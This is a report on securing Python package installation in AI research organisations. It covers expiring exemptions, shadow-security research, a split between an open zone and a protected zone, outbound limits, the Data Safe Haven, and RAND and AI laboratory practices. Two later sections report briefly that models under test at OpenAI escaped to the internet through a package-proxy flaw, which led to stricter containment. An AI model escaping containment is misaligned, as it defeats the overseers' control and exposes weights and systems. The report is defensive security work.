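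Blocking public sources on the office network can prevent workarounds that use conda or containers, if the block covers conda's servers and the public container registries. It has no effect on a personal laptop at home, where the only effective protection is to keep the organisation's credentials off the laptop.

### How a temporary exemption becomes permanent

Some automated jobs in Mozilla's build tools for Firefox used versions of pip too old to check hashes, so the developers added an option to turn hash checking off. In *Remove ability to disable hash checking mode in virtualenv.install_pip_requirements*, ahal asked for the option to be removed once every job had a newer pip. The request was still open eight years later. By then the old versions of pip were probably no longer in use, though the open request does not prove that anyone still turned hash checking off.

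An exemption requested to solve an immediate problem is likely to remain after the problem is solved. The person who requested it gains nothing by removing it and risks breaking a working project. The security team may not know whether anyone still depends on it. Meanwhile, colleagues copy the project's configuration, including the exemption, into new projects, and after a year or two nobody remembers why it was needed.

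Exemptions build up quickly if they don't expire. A group that grants five a week will have about ten open at any time if each lasts two weeks, but 260 after a year if none expires.

An expiry date reverses the incentive, because anyone who still needs the exemption has to ask again. Narrow exemptions also do less damage when people forget them. Sobol's example exempts a single version, such as `package-with-critical-hotfix@1.2.3`, from the waiting period. The exemption does not cover the next release, and it has no effect once version 1.2.3 is old enough to pass the normal wait.

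### Why employees get round security rules

Research on workplace security suggests that most people who break the rules are neither careless nor hostile. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The interviewees weighed the actual and expected drawbacks and benefits for themselves against what they thought the organisation gained or lost. Beautement and colleagues compared willingness to comply to a financial budget, and found that compliance falls once the effort required exceeds what people will tolerate.

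The budget covers all security tasks together. A researcher who has already struggled with a slow remote connection and three login prompts may have little patience left for a package request. A security team that looks only at its own approval form could conclude that the five minutes it takes are trivial.

The interviews in Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security*, show what people do when the budget runs out. Researchers spoke to 118 employees of a multinational company for about 50 minutes each, then sorted the transcripts by theme. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described steps they took to protect it. Many also got round the official rules:

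| What employees reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security measures blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rules slowed their work | 47 |
| They used unapproved methods when security blocked a task | 43 |
| They found their own solution because IT support was slow | 38 |
| Staff used colleagues' accounts because access took too long to arrive | 13 |

One interviewee described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the systems they needed and used other people's logins in the meantime. Another carried two company laptops, a locked one for daily work and an unlocked one for installing software. Kirlappos and colleagues call such practices "shadow security", because employees try to protect the organisation in their own way, out of sight of its security staff. For instance, one person copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards.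 These measures can give a false sense of safety, since the people who invent them may not know all the risks.

Fifty-seven interviewees said they took in security messages through discussion with their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. In a research group, a senior researcher who shares a configuration file with the checks turned off could influence colleagues more than the written policy does.

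The figures come from one company, and the interviewees were volunteers who answered a staff newsletter. They worked in departments such as customer service, finance and IT, and the interviews covered security in general, not software packages in particular. The counts may also be low, because the interviewers did not press people to admit breaking rules. *Comply or die is dead*, which analysed interviews with 126 employees, also points to conflict between security and productive work, but it seems to draw on much of the same material, so it is weak independent confirmation.

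### Evidence from developers and data analysts

Surveys of developers give some idea of how these findings apply to packages. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) surveyed 134 developers and found that version pinning was among the three most common safeguards they used. The developers gave the cost of a vetting process for open-source components a median score of 3, while experts gave it 5. Developers may therefore be more open to vetting than security teams fear, or they may have underestimated the work because somebody else would do it.

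Data analysts seem to have less experience with such controls. Best Practice and Impact's *The state of UK public sector analysis code* (2023) surveyed 1,297 British government analysts. Of those who wrote code at work, 29% regularly managed their dependencies, while 45% regularly used version control. About 13% of all respondents said Python was not available to them, and another 13% did not know whether it was. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for analysts in general. The questions about access covered whole programming languages, so the answers are weak evidence of how often an approval system blocks a single package.

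At a meeting in July 2025, officials from six US government agencies noted that data scientists develop many AI systems and wondered whether these people had received any security training (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026, *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*). This concern was not based on measurements. Training alone would probably not solve the problem, since nearly everyone Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed already knew that security mattered.

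### Making the approved route easier

The best-supported remedy is to make the secure option the default. In the shadow security interviews, 19 people said they had behaved securely because it took almost no effort or was part of something they did anyway. One described a new office with shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out overnight because somebody else might sit there the next day. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) also argues that people are much more likely to act securely when the secure option is the default and the insecure one takes more time or effort.

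A new laptop, cluster account or container image should come with the internal mirror and the waiting period already configured. If the mirror is also faster than PyPI, researchers have little reason to change the settings. Participants at both supply-chain meetings called this a "paved path", a ready-made way of working that is secure without extra effort.

Research organisations differ in how much effort it takes to install software through approved routes. Northwestern IT's *Managing Software and Code* describes a secure research environment in which the IT department must approve every installation. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Requesting code and packages* describes one in which researchers can browse an internal package manager, install what they need, and request some other code. If the idea of a compliance budget is right, the Australian arrangement should lead to fewer workarounds,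 because routine installs use up none of the budget.

Exemptions also need to be quick. A researcher who can get a two-week exemption in ten minutes has little reason to look for an unofficial route, and the security team knows about the exemption. At the Seattle Times, Sobol's team planned for exceptions from the start, recorded the reason for each one and kept its other checks active when it lifted the waiting period. The team expected to spend about 15 minutes reviewing each new dependency with an install script. Its trial covered one service and had only just begun, so it shows that the procedure is practical but not yet that it prevents bypassing.

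A team can use logs to find remaining workarounds. If a machine runs Python jobs every day but has not contacted the mirror for a month, it may be getting its packages somewhere else. A log of refused downloads is just as useful, since a package that twenty people have tried to install is an obvious candidate for the next review. Each use of an exemption should also be logged, so that the team can safely close exemptions nobody has used for a month.

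Kirlappos and colleagues warn that heavy-handed enforcement increases tension between staff and the security team, and recommend treating workarounds as evidence of where the rules do not fit the work. Eight of their interviewees felt that the company had ignored security problems they reported. A researcher who asks for a missing package and gets no reply is likely to feel ignored too, and may not ask next time.

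Where a bypass would be too dangerous, the organisation can cut off network access. The practitioners at the September meeting favoured build machines that lose all outbound access once they have downloaded their dependencies, and considered this more reliable than rules or reputation scores. It works well for a build with a known list of packages, but a researcher trying out unfamiliar libraries would have to keep reopening the connection.

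## Matching the rules to what a machine can reach

An organisation can try out unfamiliar libraries on some machines and run jobs with a known list of packages on others. It can then set each machine's package rules according to what that machine can reach, with strict rules where it can read unreleased weights and looser ones where there is little worth stealing.

### Two zones

In the open zone, researchers can install almost any package from PyPI, a nightly index or Git. Their downloads go through a mirror that logs who downloaded what, so the security team knows which machines to rebuild after an attack. The machines have GPUs, public datasets and public models, but no unreleased weights or long-lived credentials. A researcher who needs to save results gets a token that expires within hours and can write to only one folder.

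In the protected zone, jobs can load real weights, but nobody installs packages. Each job runs in a locked environment that a build service assembled from an internal snapshot, an immutable copy of package files. The job can send data only to a short list of destinations.

A machine can also reach anything its credentials open. A laptop with no weights on its disk but a cloud key for the checkpoint storage belongs under the strict rules until somebody removes the key. A job can also be more sensitive than its inputs. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) therefore classifies each phase of a project by its data, planned analysis and expected results together. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning a public model on confidential data belongs in the protected zone from the start.

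The open zone still holds valuable material, because researchers write their code there. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and are much harder to contain than weights. They accept that an organisation may reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its techniques. An organisation that adopts two zones makes that choice, and it should keep its most valuable training code out of the open zone.

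### Limiting what can leave

Outbound limits can restrict where data goes and how fast. Anthropic describes limits on speed in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the security and misuse protections it applies to more capable models. Model weights are so large that a slow enough connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. Sending a file of *S* bytes over a connection of *B* bits a second takes 8*S*/*B* seconds. The sizes below are illustrative.

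| What an attacker sends | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Code repository | 50 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| SSH key | 3 kilobytes | Under 1 millisecond | 2.4 milliseconds |

A speed limit does nothing to prevent the theft of keys and very little to prevent the theft of code, so the protected zone also needs a list of permitted destinations. The list has to cover DNS, which the torchtriton malware used to send out stolen files. It also has to be specific, because if it permits a cloud provider's general storage address, an attacker can upload to their own account with the same provider. Permitting all of GitHub would leave a similar gap.

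### Promoting an environment

An environment that works in the open zone moves to the protected one in six steps.

1. Snapshot: the mirror copies every file the environment uses into a dated folder, including build tools and the exact Git commit.
2. Lock: a locking tool chooses versions from that folder alone and records their hashes. Because the snapshot comes first, the lockfile contains no addresses on PyPI.
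3. Scan: the system checks the files against lists of known malware, looks for new startup files, and passes unfamiliar code to a reviewer.
4. Build: a disposable machine with no internet access and no credentials compiles what needs compiling and assembles a container image. The system then scans the result, because a finished package can contain malware that doesn't appear in its public source.
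5. Sign: a separate service signs the image's hash. The build machine never holds the signing key, so a malicious build script can't steal it.
6. Run: the cluster checks the signature and refuses any image without one.

The build machine has to compile the library again because malware on the researcher's machine could have altered the working copy there. Building offline also exposes omissions, because a setup script that tries to download a wheel from GitHub, as `flash-attn`'s does, will fail or fall back to compiling.

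The signature shows only that an environment went through these steps. It should expire after a few months, or old environments with known flaws will run indefinitely. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a white paper from Google, covers datasets and saved models as well as software. A promotion system should likewise record the hash of every data file that enters the protected zone with the environment.

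### Last night's PyTorch and an obscure library

Suppose a researcher wants to try a new attention method on Friday 4 December 2026. The method needs the previous night's PyTorch build and `somelib`, a library with GPU code and about 40 users, available only from a Git repository. Few of the times below are based on measurements.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Download PyTorch and its companion packages in the open zone | 2 min | Assumed |
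| Compile `somelib` in the open zone | 5 min | Measured for a similar library |
| Fill in the promotion request | 5 min | Assumed |
| Snapshot | 2 min | Assumed |
| Lock | 1 min | Assumed |
| Automatic scan | 5 min | Assumed |
| Wait for a reviewer | 45 min | Assumed |
| Review `somelib` | 15 min | Estimate by the Seattle Times team for a package with an install script |
| Compile `somelib` again on the build machine | 5 min | Measured for a similar library |
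| Assemble, scan and sign the image | 10 min | Assumed |
| Start the job and check that it works | 5 min | Assumed |

The similar library is `flash-attn`. Without the build tool `ninja`, the two builds would add almost four hours to the total.

The researcher can start experimenting after 7 minutes. Promotion takes another 93 minutes, nearly half of which is spent waiting for a reviewer. If the same approval were required before any installation, the researcher would have to wait for a reviewer before finding out whether the library was useful.

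Most libraries that researchers try will never need promotion, so the review queue is also shorter. Suppose researchers try 45 new packages a day and promote one in ten. In the earlier queueing example, with capacity for 50 reviews a day, the mean time to a decision falls from 96 minutes to about 11.

A waiting period delays the job far more than any step in the table. If the protected zone requires releases to be three days old, Friday's nightly build qualifies on Monday 7 December. The researcher can test on a public model in the meantime. If the job can't wait, the organisation can allow that one build by date and run the job with no outbound access.

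### The Data Safe Haven

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, sets package rules in much this way in its Data Safe Haven. The system creates a separate cloud environment for each project that uses sensitive data. Arenas and colleagues described the design, which has five tiers of sensitivity, in 2019.

| Tier | Typical material | Python and R packages | Outbound internet |
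|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Public data, or data meant for publication | Anything, straight from the public indexes | Open |
| 2 | Personal data with strong pseudonyms, or mildly confidential business data | Anything, from a mirror up to six weeks behind | None |
| 3 | Other personal data, or commercially sensitive data | Allowlisted packages only | None |
| 4 | Data that could endanger people or attract state attackers | Allowlisted packages only | None |

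According to the Alan Turing Institute's current *Turing security configuration*, Tier 2 users can still install any package from PyPI or CRAN, R's public index, while Tier 3 users can install only packages agreed in advance. The system does not currently support Tier 4. Researchers have no administrator rights, but they can install libraries in their own user space.

Tier 2 is the most useful precedent for machine learning. Its users can install nearly everything on PyPI, including malicious packages, but Arenas and colleagues considered the risk from those packages low because the environment has no internet connection. They warned that long delays in updating the mirror would hold back security fixes and annoy researchers, who tend to adopt new packages early, so they wanted critical fixes to skip the delay.

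Tier 3 requires much more administration. The Alan Turing Institute's *Managing allowlists* describes a plain text file with one package name per line. Every dependency needs its own line, so an example that gives users three R packages lists eight names. The file doesn't specify versions, so it would not stop a hijacked release of an approved package, and the environment's isolation has to protect against that.

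To add a package to the default list, a user opens a public request on GitHub. The Alan Turing Institute's *Software approval policy* requires the user to say whether the package is the most widely supported one for the job, what it makes possible, and what risks it or its dependencies might bring. A member of the project team decides, and a rejection must come with reasons. After an approval, someone still has to accept the change to the list, and the administrators of each running environment choose whether to adopt it. The policy favours approval but sets no deadline for a decision.

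`somelib` would probably do badly under the rules that Arenas and colleagues proposed, which select packages by features that are easy to check, such as the size of the user community and how often updates appear. A library with 40 users fails on community size. It would have to enter through the route that the design provides for software from outside the package indexes. The researcher uploads the code to a storage area that they can write to but not read, and loses access to that area while somebody reviews the code. After the review, the code appears inside the environment as read-only files.

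The design has a quicker route for software the team knows it will need. Staff install it on a new virtual machine that has internet access but no data, then move the machine permanently into the secure environment. This is similar to the promotion described above, but without the signature. The paper also recommends supplying PyTorch and TensorFlow preinstalled, because researchers find them hard to configure.

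The paper's account of what users dislike is based on its authors' assumptions, not a survey. They expected researchers to decline to join projects with cumbersome security, or to copy data to their own devices to make the work easier, which the paper calls "workaround breach". They concluded that classifying data too strictly makes a leak more likely. The interviews on shadow security suggest the same.

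Keeping data in place is similarly important in other isolated research systems. The UK Data Service's Secure Lab blocks all data downloads, according to Arenas and colleagues, and a platform run by Swansea University can create a new environment for each project on request. These systems mostly serve people who analyse datasets, so they are weaker evidence about training clusters, where jobs compile GPU code and produce terabytes of checkpoints.

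### What RAND recommends

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out the most detailed public benchmarks for protecting weights. It defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the one before.

At the first level, an organisation reviews the reputation of software before adopting it and compares it with the alternatives. This applies only to software "central to the organization's operations", so a library that one researcher needs for an afternoon would not be reviewed. At the second level, weights must stay on servers and off laptops, and people may reach them only through the internal network, with a hardware security key. RAND expects researchers to copy weights to other servers, and asks for either a mechanism that prevents improper copies or regular searches for them. An open zone needs the same searches, because a machine holding even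 one forgotten checkpoint is in the wrong zone.

The second level also requires security updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 days on production systems. A seven-day waiting period with no exemption for security fixes would use up the entire first deadline. A mirror running six weeks behind would miss both. A separate RAND list of controls includes regular vulnerability scans of the systems that manage weights, which would show whether promoted environments have fallen behind.

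Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have their own five levels for protecting techniques, and they introduce network segmentation and supply chain checks at the third. They think leading AI companies could probably start on that level now. All of this is advice, which RAND describes as a way to work out what a given level of protection would require. It provides little evidence of what any company has done.

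### What AI laboratories say they do

Three company documents describe actual systems. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company's research clusters were designed at the time. Anthropic's 2025 report lists measures the company had put in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company tightened controls on its clusters after the July incident in which models under test reached the internet.

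| Subject | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | No rules described | Dependency scanning and package verification, without details | No rules described |
| Programs | Extra container isolation for some risky tasks | Allowlist of executables on company devices | Stronger isolation for untrusted code |
| Outbound traffic | Listed destinations only | Speed limits, which it calls preliminary | More controls that keep risky jobs off the internet |
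| Access to weights | Several approvers, access expires | Second approver and security key, access expires | Fewer standing privileges in general |
| Exceptions | Allowed, with other safeguards to compensate | Still reducing exceptions and bypasses | Some jobs paused until they comply |

Anthropic's report also quotes the company's commitment to keep out compromised components and use only trusted code and hardware. The report's evidence that the company does this for Python packages is one sentence about scanning and verification. The company's allowlist of executables is more definite, but such lists don't control Python packages. None of the three documents gives the number of packages refused or the time researchers waited.

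The August document is the best evidence of how strict separation disrupts research. OpenAI at first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then examined the other workloads one at a time. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its environments and monitoring. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs for its Astra models were still waiting in mid-August. A company has little reason to exaggerate such delays, though OpenAI did not quantify them.

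OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models, and hijacked packages were at most a secondary concern. But the same boundary applies to both, because an isolated job can't send weights to an outsider whether the instruction comes from a model or from a `.pth` file.

### Where the separation can fail

Some experiments need the real weights from the start. A researcher who studies how an unreleased model represents facts can't learn much from a public one. If these researchers must promote an environment for every new plotting library, they will ask for exemptions. A better approach is to copy Tier 2 of the Data Safe Haven and give them the weights, a full package mirror and no outbound connection. Malware could then read the weights but would have to hide them in the results to get them out. If the organisation caps results at 100 megabytes a day, extracting a one-terabyte checkpoint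 would take 27 years. But a cap that low would also force researchers with large results to finish their analysis inside the environment.

Malware can also lie dormant until promotion. A package could check for eight large GPUs or a folder of checkpoints and do nothing on any other machine. The scanner might miss it, and the open zone would provide no warning. In the protected zone, outbound limits hinder theft but not sabotage, such as deleting checkpoints or slightly altering results. Jobs should therefore have read-only access to existing weights and write only to a folder of their own. The build service can also run each new environment next to a fake checkpoint and a fake key and raise an alarm if anything opens them, though this won't catch a program that waits a month before acting. Anthropic lists decoys of this general kind among its monitoring measures.

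Sharing storage between zones is the easiest mistake to make, because researchers like to have the same home folder everywhere. Python keeps a user's own packages in that folder and, outside a virtual environment, normally loads them at startup. A package installed with `pip install --user` in the open zone could then run inside a signed environment in the protected zone. Separate home folders prevent this, and setting `PYTHONNOUSERSITE=1` adds a second defence. Caches of compiled GPU code also need to be separate, because shared caches can be attacked too, as when the TanStack attacker used one to get into the release process.

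Data files can also carry code. Older PyTorch checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can run commands when a program loads the file. Files from the open zone should arrive in a format that holds only numbers, through a one-way transfer like the Data Safe Haven's upload area.

The package mirror can connect the zones. In July, OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in a package proxy, and the company has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The protected zone should have its own read-only copy of the snapshot, on a server that never contacts the outside.

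Arenas and colleagues bar researchers from connecting to Tiers 3 and 4 with devices on which they have administrator rights, but let them run `pip install` on the managed laptops that can connect to Tier 3. Malware installed this way could monitor the screen or misuse an open session. Researchers should install packages on open-zone servers and use the laptop only to connect.

### When the separation pays for itself

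The arrangement is worth having if it prevents more expected loss in a year than it costs:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *N* × *h* × *w* + *F*.

Here *p* is the yearly chance that a bad package leads to a serious theft, *r* is the share of that risk the two zones remove, and *L* is the loss from one theft. On the other side, *N* is the number of researchers, *h* is the hours each one loses a year, *w* is the cost of each hour, and *F* is the cost of the staff and machines that run the system.

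In an illustrative laboratory, 100 researchers each lose an hour a week for 50 weeks a year, at $200 an hour. An hour a week is about right for someone who promotes one environment a week and does other work during a third of the 93 minutes. The lost time costs $1 million a year. If the system costs another $1 million a year to run, *p* is 2% and *r* is 80%, the system breaks even if a theft would cost $125 million.

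If a theft would cost $1 billion, the expected saving is $16 million a year, eight times the cost. The next table changes one input at a time from that starting point.

| Input | Low value | Saving ÷ cost | High value | Saving ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours lost per researcher each week | 0.5 | 10.7 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Share of risk removed | 40% | 4 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Yearly chance of a theft | 0.1% | 0.4 | 10% | 40 |
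| Loss from one theft | $10 million | 0.08 | $10 billion | 80 |

The loss from a theft affects the answer most, because its plausible range is so wide, and the chance of a theft comes second. Researcher hours, the subject of most arguments about package rules, never change the answer in this example. The two inputs that matter most are also the hardest to estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe advantages that took "years and billions of dollars" to establish, which supports a high figure for a leading company, but the cost of building an advantage isn't the same as the loss from one theft.

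Moving to the new arrangement can cost more than running it. Idling 10,000 GPUs for two weeks at $2 an hour each would cost $6.7 million, more than three years of the running costs above. An organisation can avoid much of this cost by moving a few workloads at a time, before an incident forces it to stop them all.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to require strict approval on every machine. Suppose strict approval everywhere removed 90% of the risk instead of 80%, but took five hours a week from each researcher instead of one. With a $1 billion loss, the extra protection would be worth $2 million a year, but the extra lost time would cost $4 million.

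For a university group of ten that works only with public models, lost time would cost $100,000 a year, and half an engineer's time might cost $200,000. With the same chances as before, a theft would have to cost about $19 million to justify the full arrangement, which is hard to imagine for a group with no secret weights. Such a group would do better to replace its long-lived cloud keys with ones that expire, and let its researchers install what they like.
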